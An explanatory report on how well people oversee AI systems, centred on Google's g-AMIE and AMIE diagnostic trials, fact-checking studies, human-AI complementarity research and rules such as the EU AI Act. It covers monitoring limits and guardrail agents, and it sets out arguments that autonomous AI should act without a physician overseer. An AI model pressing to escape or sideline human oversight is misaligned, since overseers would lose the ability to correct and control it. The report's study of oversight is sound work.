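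The best results come from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. People with no particular skill at checking facts judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A separate AI checker, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

The AI checker also gave a confidence level for each verdict. Jain and colleagues had people judge the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This division of work raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see evidence the AI had found online.

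People did better when they saw only the AI's search results and quotations, and so had to reach their own conclusion. When they also saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. But as they gained experience, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. An employer would therefore have to keep testing whether its tools still help its overseers.

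This experiment supports using non-specialists as overseers, but its conditions were favourable. Each sentence contained a claim that a person could look up, and the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to where it might be wrong. Checking sentence by sentence would not catch an omission like Anna's deadline.

Another approach is to divide the checking between specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that no single expert can judge. An expert who cannot name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one, and many of these judgements can be combined to estimate how often the AI is right. In a simple version with four options, an expert rules out one of the three wrong options at random. If the AI has chosen the excluded option in 5% of cases, its true error rate is about 15%, because each wrong answer has a one in three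 chance of being the one excluded. A firm can use this estimate to decide how far to trust a system in general, but most of the individual errors remain in place.

### Specialists and generalists who adopt AI

*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a field experiment from the business school INSEAD, compares specialists and generalists directly, though it measures different things. The researchers studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. They randomly chose some teams to use an AI assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, while the others worked as usual.

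After three months, employees with the assistant were collaborating and sharing knowledge with more colleagues. The generalists gained most in productivity, measured by the number of projects they carried out, while the specialists gained more as sources of knowledge. Both results fit the weak form of the forecast.

However, another version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, explains that the generalists were sales staff and the specialists were technical support staff. Sales staff aren't necessarily expert generalists, even if they know a little about everything the firm offers. Project counts also don't show whether the generalists noticed when the assistant was wrong.

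## The g-AMIE trial: primary care doctors overseeing a diagnostic AI

Primary care physicians are generalists, and many of them already supervise other people's work, for example by reviewing the notes of younger colleagues or nurse practitioners and answering for the care their patients receive. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's test of whether such doctors could do the same for an AI system called g-AMIE. Independent doctors rated the AI's drafts both before and after the overseers edited them, a comparison that the IG experiment lacked.

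### How the system works

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system that interviews patients by text and works out what might be wrong with them. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because this version may not give individual medical advice. It can't tell a patient what she probably has, or recommend a test, a drug or a change in her habits. A case goes through five steps:

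1. g-AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms, medical history, medicines and family until it has a provisional list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks more questions to tell those diagnoses apart.
3. It summarises the conversation, invites the patient to correct or add anything, and explains that a doctor will review the case.
4. It writes a structured note for the doctor and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
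5. A PCP reviews and edits these, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

During the interview, a separate AI agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the reply up to three times.

The note follows the SOAP format, which sets out what the patient reports (subjective), any measurements such as temperature (objective), the possible diagnoses with reasons (assessment), and the tests, treatment and follow-up (plan). The PCP reads it in the "clinician cockpit", a review screen that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. The screen shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can change any part of the note or the message. She can review the case whenever it suits her, but she remains accountable for the decision.

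In one test case, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with a burning pain in her stomach. g-AMIE asked many questions but did not ask whether she had vomited blood. When it invited her to add anything, she mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. The note listed a stomach ulcer as the most likely cause and recommended an urgent endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach with a camera. The overseer added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, then approved the message, but did not add the name or dose of the acid-reducing drug in the plan. When human clinicians interviewed the same patient, the reviewed plans included both.

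### The trial

Vedadi and colleagues used 60 invented cases. Under British guidance, physician assistants are expected to handle the conditions in half of these cases independently, but not those in the other half. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. One group was 20 early-career PCPs. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but have less training than doctors and often work under supervision. Like g-AMIE, both groups had to take the history by text, give no advice, and write a note and a message for an overseer.

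Another 20 PCPs acted as overseers. All were meant to have at least five years' experience and to have supervised others, and their median experience was 12 years. Vedadi and colleagues asked them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. Another 19 PCPs, who could see the correct diagnosis and recommended next steps, then rated the interviews, notes, edits and decisions. The actors, overseers and raters weren't told whether a person or an AI had done the interview, although g-AMIE's notes were much longer, which may have revealed that an AI wrote them.

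| | g-AMIE | Early-career PCPs | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Likeliest diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps that the plan included | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message approved by the overseer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Combined work of interviewer and overseer rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

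g-AMIE was much better at diagnosis than either control group. Its full list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 91.7% of cases. The plans were much weaker in all three groups, so the overseers had plenty of room to improve them. A program based on Google's Gemini model, which also powers g-AMIE, scored the diagnoses and next steps in the table. That might have favoured g-AMIE, but the human raters also preferred its diagnoses and plans.

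Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. At that rate, a doctor with time for 30 consultations could review 50 cases instead. If she also had to hold a full consultation with the 6.7% of patients whose message she didn't approve, she could handle 45. This gain is useful but far smaller than in economic models where reading AI agents' work takes no time and one expert can support hundreds of them. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than those of the human clinicians, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

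### What the overseers' edits did

Across all three groups, the overseers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed. For g-AMIE's plans, the figure was 50%.

The raters saw much less benefit from the edits, which improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left them no better or worse in 43. The overseers' edits improved the diagnosis in 12 cases when early-career PCPs had written the draft, and in 10 when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had. The same overseers were therefore more useful when they started from a weaker draft. This fits the general rule that an overseer must meet a higher standard as the system improves.

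If an edit were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But g-AMIE's drafts started with high ratings. A draft with the top rating can only stay there or fall, so random differences in scoring would make edits look harmful. Vedadi and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and they found no statistically significant improvement in diagnoses or plans after editing. The safest reading is that the overseers didn't reliably help with diagnosis and may have done some harm, which gives limited support to the argument that physicians make AI decisions worse.

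The edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to worsen its choice of tests, which was already strong in the drafts, but they improved its recommendations for follow-up.

Many edits only shortened the notes, and overseers often deleted g-AMIE's explanation of why it favoured one diagnosis over another. The technology specialists at IG also cut useful material from an AI's drafts, but they were working outside their field, while these overseers were experienced doctors reviewing medical notes. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that habits suited to notes written by people, such as preferring short ones, may not suit notes written by AI.

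### Errors they caught and errors they missed

Vedadi and colleagues found that the overseers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which appeared at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the early-career PCPs and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one such case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so played down the chance of an inflamed gallbladder. The overseers could compare the note with the conversation, which was on the same screen.

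Missing steps were harder to catch. As with the deadline in Anna's tax advice, the overseer had to think of the missing item herself. Overseers often added an escalation (a move to a higher level of care, such as a hospital) when the draft lacked one. Even so, raters found several cases where the plan lacked a needed escalation, while unnecessary escalations were rare. Raters also often found tests and treatments missing.

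In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the raters said that the overseer had not edited the patient message appropriately. The overseer could have left a problem in place or changed something that was fine, so this figure doesn't measure how often overseers caught problems. But since the overseers approved 93.3% of the messages, an experienced doctor's approval was a weak guarantee of quality.

The raters could also have been wrong. They were PCPs with the same median experience as the overseers, so some of these cases may be ordinary disagreements between colleagues. Some overseers said they edited notes to suit other doctors or the billing department, which a rater might not have valued. But the raters, unlike the overseers, knew the correct diagnosis, so they are more believable on diagnosis than on style.

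### An unfamiliar way to work

Vedadi and colleagues warn repeatedly against using the trial to compare AI with clinicians. Doctors don't normally interview patients entirely by text without sharing their opinions. Medical schools teach them to link their questions to possible diagnoses, and withholding those diagnoses may have disrupted their reasoning. This might help explain why the early-career PCPs did worse on many measures than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also had more experience on average. None of the clinicians had trained for the task. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, say the workflow probably makes clinicians look much less capable than they are, and nobody should conclude from it that g-AMIE is better.

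The task was also new to the overseers. They could only approve a message or ask for a follow-up consultation, and some said in interviews that they wanted other options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or sending the patient straight to emergency care. With those options, they might have approved fewer messages. They also found editing mentally demanding and complained about long, dense paragraphs in the notes. Vedadi and colleagues expect that training and a better interface would help doctors and AI work better together, which is plausible but untested.

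The actors followed scripts, and the 60 cases weren't a representative sample of clinic cases. The trial also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the research.

### Real patients in Boston

From April to November 2025, a different version of AMIE interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 patients completed a text chat with AMIE and 98 then saw a clinician as planned. The patients had new, non-emergency complaints. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

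Unlike g-AMIE, this version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss at their appointment. The study therefore split oversight between two people. A safety supervisor, a specialist in internal medicine, watched each chat live on a shared screen. She had to stop it if she saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards she spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different clinician saw the patient up to five days later, with a transcript and summary of the chat to read beforehand.

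The supervisors never had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions when a supervisor interjected: to check for a possible emergency, to explain when to seek urgent help, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

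The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging but compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study would have produced more than 40 stops. The result also doesn't show how many problems the supervisors would have caught, because nobody planted errors or checked their detection rate. Live monitoring also saves doctors no time, because one has to watch the chat before another sees the patient.

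AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each patient. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and first in 56%. Three doctors determined the final diagnosis from patients' records eight weeks after the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed it, so it rested on clinicians' judgement. Many of those clinicians had already seen AMIE's list, which may have influenced their diagnosis and made AMIE look more accurate than it was.

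Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate their plans were. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) point out in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the clinicians could examine patients, read their records and draw on their knowledge of the clinic. AMIE had only the chat, so it tended to consider more possibilities, and ruling those out takes more tests. A doctor overseeing AMIE could therefore improve its plans by dropping unnecessary tests. But the study can't show whether doctors would do this, because the clinicians never saw AMIE's plans.

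The clinicians didn't always read the AI's transcripts either. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to email these documents, and some arrived late. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the study team sent the transcript to the trainee and not to the supervising senior doctor. Clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of the 44 cases where they did read it. Several said it let them spend the visit checking information instead of gathering it.

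AMIE's confidence rose as a chat went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right, so it did not indicate which cases needed a closer look. People in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study had raised accuracy by concentrating on the answers the AI was least sure of, but an overseer of AMIE would need another way to choose which cases to focus on.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE left patients better off. Google is trying to answer that with a larger study. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in February 2026 a trial with Included Health, an American provider of remote care. Once an ethics board approved it, the trial would recruit patients across the country and compare AI-supported care with standard practice. Google has since said that it has launched the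 study, but there are no results yet.

### A generalist overseer with no specialist to compare

The overseers in the g-AMIE trial had much of what an overseer needs under the generalist forecast. They had broad training and long experience, had supervised other people, and could read the whole conversation before deciding. The medical conditions were also within their own profession, so their knowledge distance was far smaller than that of the head of the advisory firm when she moves from tax to contracts. If they couldn't reliably improve the AI's diagnoses, someone judging work further from her training would probably find it even harder.

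But we can't tell from the trial whether generalists were the problem, because no specialists reviewed the same drafts. A gastroenterologist, who treats diseases of the digestive system, would probably have noticed that Amy's plan lacked the name and dose of a drug, but might also have ordered more tests than Amy needed, or done no better than the PCPs because g-AMIE's diagnosis was already good. In a different AMIE study, on managing disease over time, Google used specialists only to compare the system with 21 primary care doctors, not to oversee it.

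Specialists would also be hard to organise as overseers for new patients. Pain in the upper abdomen can come from the stomach, the gallbladder or the heart, so someone has to decide which specialist should look at the case. A generalist could review each case first and send the difficult ones on, but missed escalations were among the errors that the overseers in this trial failed to catch.

The comparison will matter more as AMIE moves into specialist medicine. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* already describes tests with patient actors in oncology, cardiology and ophthalmology. A PCP approving AMIE's advice on chemotherapy would be working much further outside her training than any overseer in the g-AMIE trial, and the obvious test would be to compare her with an oncologist.

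## The generalist-specialist physician, and the case for no physician overseer

The doctors who reviewed the AI system in Google's g-AMIE trial were trained for an ordinary primary care job. *How AI will redefine care delivery* (Kocher, Nolan-Mangini and Wachter, 2026) proposes a new kind of doctor, the "generalist-specialist", who would use AI to treat a whole group of related diseases. Other writers think AI will soon do better without a doctor checking it.

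### One doctor for a group of diseases

According to Kocher and colleagues, medicine split into specialties because nobody could master all of it and stay up to date. Training programmes, billing rules and malpractice standards then made the divisions permanent. AI now passes specialist exams and gives advice that agrees with specialist guidelines, which weakens the original reason for specialising. Kocher and colleagues admit AI is less reliable at following one patient's messy history over time, but expect it to improve quickly.

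The divisions between medical specialties are hard on patients. People with several chronic illnesses may see as many as 16 clinicians in a year, and a typical primary care physician deals with 229 other physicians, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*. Kocher and colleagues would merge cardiology, endocrinology (hormones and diabetes) and nephrology (kidneys) into one "cardiometabolic" field. Rheumatology, infectious disease and gastroenterology would form another, and neurology would join psychiatry.

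Their main example is a patient with diabetes, high blood pressure and early chronic kidney disease, who might now see three specialists. Her conditions are connected, because high blood sugar and high blood pressure both damage the kidneys. Suppose her cardiologist prescribes an ACE inhibitor, a common drug that lowers blood pressure and helps protect the kidneys. It can also raise potassium to a dangerous level, so somebody has to order a blood test soon afterwards, and each doctor might assume another has done it. Later, the nephrologist might see that her kidney function is declining, which can mean she needs a lower dose of a diabetes drug the endocrinologist prescribed.

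A cardiometabolic doctor would be responsible for all of this. AI would give her the current guidelines for each disease, and she would decide what to do when they conflict.

This case is fairly easy, though. Primary care physicians already treat many such patients without a referral, so it is a better argument against divided care than for the need for AI. Kocher and colleagues also give a harder example, in which a patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, develops inflammatory arthritis. One doctor could perhaps choose the drugs for both, but someone trained in endoscopy would still have to look inside the gut.

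Kocher and colleagues make an exception for procedures like that. Surgery would hardly change, and gastroenterologists would do more procedures and fewer consultations. Subspecialists would also keep the rare diagnoses and the most severe cases. The new doctors would work between primary care and the subspecialists and follow patients with moderately to highly complex conditions long term.

The generalist-specialist is closer to an expert generalist than a primary care physician is, because she would know several neighbouring fields in depth. Her knowledge distance would also be small. But subspecialists would remain, so the proposal fits only the weak form of the forecast.

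### What would have to change

Doctors would need new ways to qualify. Kocher and colleagues suggest certificates for a whole domain, such as cardiometabolic disease, and hospital privileges that depend on demonstrated competence. They also want malpractice standards to accept AI-assisted care that follows the evidence. At present, when a patient's condition falls outside a doctor's specialty, she may refer the patient mainly to protect herself from liability.

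Kocher and colleagues recognise that a doctor working at the edge of her training might miss something or trust a mistaken AI, so they call for clear rules on when to refer a patient to a subspecialist. But a rule works only if the doctor notices that it applies, and missed escalations were among the errors in the g-AMIE trial.

Payment is another problem, because many American insurers pay for each service. The trouble of arranging a referral currently limits how much care patients get, but if AI let one doctor do more herself, she could bill for more, and total spending might rise. Kocher and colleagues therefore suggest trying a fixed monthly payment per patient for all cardiology, endocrinology and nephrology care. This would remove the incentive to do too much but could create one to do too little, including referring too few patients to subspecialists.

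Nobody has tested the proposal. Kocher and colleagues mention their own unpublished experiments, in which AI and physicians agreed closely on referrals to specialists. This agreement doesn't show that one doctor could safely care for a patient instead of referring her.

### The case for depth

Many specialists would say that medicine is instead becoming more specialized. Akhtar and Camporota (2026), in *Generalism and specialism*, argue that advances in diagnosis and treatment require deeper expertise in narrower fields. They work at a London hospital trust and were responding to calls for more generalism in Britain's National Health Service, not to Kocher and colleagues. They don't discuss AI.

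Akhtar and Camporota reject the idea that patients should see a generalist because they have several diseases. The diseases may interact in dangerous ways that only someone with deep knowledge understands, and seeing a specialist too late may harm the patient. Patients in their eighties and nineties now routinely have complex heart procedures and advanced cancer treatment. A doctor who tries to keep up with several fast-moving fields may make superficial decisions, or be too cautious to offer a treatment that would help.

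They also think the appeal of "expert generalists" often comes from frustration with problems such as bed shortages and poor information systems, which a new kind of doctor wouldn't fix. British trainees in cardiology and other specialties already spend so much time on general medicine that they lose practice in their own field.

AI could address part of this, since it can keep up with new research in many fields at once. It can't give a doctor practice at procedures, and it may not help her recognise an unusual interaction that it has missed too. Akhtar and Camporota value generalists highly, but for their ability to assess unexplained illness and know when to involve a specialist, which they regard as a separate skill.

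*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing whether AI can give generalists a specialist's knowledge. The study used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 doctors, 23 of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases, some with AI and some without.

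The generalists did better with AI, which supports Kocher and colleagues. But they often left out useful steps that the AI had recommended, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included those steps, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the AI they used. The panel's opinions set the standard and no group of specialists took the test, so we don't know whether specialists would have used the AI's advice better.

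### The case for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 the American medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks:

- getting relevant information from patients
- working out the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
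- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They expect AI alone to do these tasks better than doctors, with or without AI. A human in the loop would then make care worse. They think autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

Emanuel explained the reasoning in an interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026). If AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has very few mistakes to find and many chances to introduce her own. If she caught 60% of the AI's mistakes, she would still do more harm than good if she wrongly changed more than about 6 in every 10,000 correct answers.

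The evidence that AI has reached this point is mixed. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies behind the argument. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A voice-based AI had impressive results in a trial with real patients, though its task was narrow and had a measurable target. With the AI, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

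Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Wachter, who helped write the generalist-specialist proposal, accepts that AI often beats doctors when it has the relevant facts, but doubts that patients know which facts matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the cases to it. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms and garbled them, for example by turning the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache". Wachter published their reply in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026).

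They also pointed to a study of 461 real visits in which AI chatted with patients online before they saw a doctor. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that experts judged the AI's treatment recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations, though some may not have read them, as happened with AMIE's transcripts in Boston. The study covered simple complaints in virtual urgent care, mainly respiratory and urinary. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the AI wasn't confident enough to give a recommendation in 21% of cases.

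### Who stands to gain, and what doctors want

People on both sides have financial interests. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company run by his son Neal. Kocher and Nolan-Mangini work at the investment firm Venrock. Kolata reported in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* that many doctors who have thought deeply about AI in medicine have also worked with AI companies. Doctors who defend their role have jobs and incomes to protect.

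In a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, no respondents thought AI should manage routine decisions without a physician's oversight, and 99% wanted physicians to have final authority. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, which reports the survey, gives no sample size, and the answers don't show whether that authority improves care.

Many doctors already use AI for some of the disputed tasks. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% said they used AI at work. Of those, 30% used it to create treatment plans and 17% to help with diagnosis.

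The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, rejected the idea that medicine is just a set of such tasks (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). By contrast, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in the autumn that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*).

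### Do doctors make the AI worse?

The claim that a human in the loop does harm rests largely on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

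This evidence has limits. The experiments' results varied enormously, and few can have used modern language models, since they date from 2020 to mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

A later review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI didn't outperform AI alone, according to Medical Economics. This doesn't show that the doctors made things worse. A doctor who leaves accuracy unchanged still costs money, but she may be worth keeping for other reasons.

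Better ways of working together can narrow the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) followed up an earlier trial in which doctors using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. They customised GPT-4 to compare its view of a case with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. The 70 doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85% when they saw its view first. The paper reports the score for the AI alone as 87% in its results and 90% in its abstract, but the difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it wasn't statistically significant.

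Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested doctors within their own specialty. Working alone, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

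The published counts imply that the AI's answer was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by always accepting it. They finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, a detection rate of 34%, but with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right. Deep knowledge of the field wasn't enough to make them good overseers, at least on this kind of question.

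| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues' medical cases | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Chanda and colleagues' skin questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The first two rows come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but people working with it outperformed the AI alone only in the task where people alone also did.

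Chanda and colleagues also found that citations can mislead. Some doctors had the right answer before the AI showed them a wrong one. When none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, 23 of 25 doctors kept their own, but only 8 of 23 kept theirs when at least one source seemed to support the AI. The samples are small, but the results suggest that links to the relevant rules could make a mistake in the advisory firm's tax advice more convincing.

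Doctors can also trust AI too little. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are the most likely to override algorithms, even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. If so, specialists might make more wrong overrides than generalists, although Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In a study of 227 radiologists, AI help didn't improve average accuracy because the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, proposed in a talk covered by *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that AI should read the scans it is confident about and doctors should read the rest. This requires the AI's confidence to predict its accuracy, and AMIE's confidence did not do so in Boston.

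Doctors seem to add more when the task is writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals preferred AI drafts revised by a doctor to explanations by either a doctor or AI alone. The explanations were about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. The study took place at a single centre and used invented scenarios, but Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions.

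### What average accuracy leaves out

A doctor who lowers average accuracy could still make care safer. Suppose AI alone makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, 20 of them severe, and a doctor working with it makes 400, 4 of them severe. If a severe error does as much harm as 100 minor ones, the doctor cuts total harm by more than half.

Wu and colleagues' results don't show doctors doing this. Their scoring gave severe errors more weight, and the doctors using AI still scored below many AI systems alone. The AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which overseers also tend to miss. However, 100 cases are too few to reveal much about very rare mistakes. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would have only about a 10% chance of appearing among them.

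For a patient who can't see a doctor, the alternative to AI may be no care. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system in their main comparison. Researchers interviewed by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of doctors.

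Better clinical decisions may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. AI improved the clinicians' decisions and records, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show how AI would perform alone. But it weakens any argument that relies only on scores for diagnosis and treatment plans.

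AI also can't examine a patient. Someone has to check the feet of the woman with diabetes for sores she can't feel, and press on a painful abdomen. That person could be a nurse and doesn't have to oversee the AI. Prasad, an oncologist who finds the JAMA argument plausible, says a patient with cancer doesn't have to get comfort from an oncologist either. Examination and comfort are good reasons to keep people in medicine, but weaker reasons to let a doctor overrule the AI.

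Consent is more difficult, because two treatments may be equally sound medically and the right choice may depend on what risks the patient is willing to take. A patient could in principle agree to care from AI alone, but legal researchers at Bar-Ilan University note that patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgement. Telling them they are dealing with AI may not be enough to protect them, and neither may keeping a human somewhere in the process. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article in which the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors must keep the job of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes.

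Owning the outcome can put the doctor in an unfair position. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool flags probable cancer. Accepting the AI's opinion may lead to a needless biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to justify her decision in writing and could harm the patient if she is wrong. Toro-Tobon and his co-authors think that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor for trusting a system that was right the last 20 times.

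Removing the doctor would leave it unclear who pays when the AI is wrong. American liability rules assume that a human supervises care, and insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, according to epocrates. Emanuel says liability and payment are among the problems that must be solved before autonomous AI can spread, and he expects the public to be less forgiving of a death caused by a machine than of one caused by a person.

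## Rules on who must oversee automated work and answer for it

Liability for autonomous medical AI is unsettled, but lawmakers and regulators have begun to decide who must oversee AI in several kinds of work. They usually keep a person in charge, but four recent sets of rules differ on what that person needs to know.

| | Who may fill the role | What the person must do | Is it open to an expert generalist? |
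|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Anyone with the necessary competence, training and authority | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Yes, if she is competent to oversee that system |
| California's SB 1120, health insurance | A licensed clinician competent in the specific clinical issues | Review the case and make any decision to refuse care | Only if she is a clinician, and only within her competence |
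| Garfield, an AI law firm in England | Named solicitors | Supervise the system and answer for its output | Only if she is a solicitor |
| STOC 2027, a computer science conference | Any author of the paper | Explain the work in a video | Yes, if she can explain it |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the duty of oversight between two parties. The provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must choose those people. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

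- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Faas and colleagues call the last two abilities causal power. The others mostly concern knowledge of the AI system, not of the subject it deals with. Someone could know exactly how a system for ranking job applicants tends to fail and still not know what makes a good nurse. People can also be aware of automation bias and fail to resist it, as Virk and Liu's forewarned participants did.

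The European Commission's *Article 26* partly fills this gap. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. It doesn't define competence or require a licence, so a generalist could lawfully fill the role. But the deployer should be able to show that she is competent to oversee the system, which gets harder as her knowledge distance grows. At the moment, deployers may have little evidence of this. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

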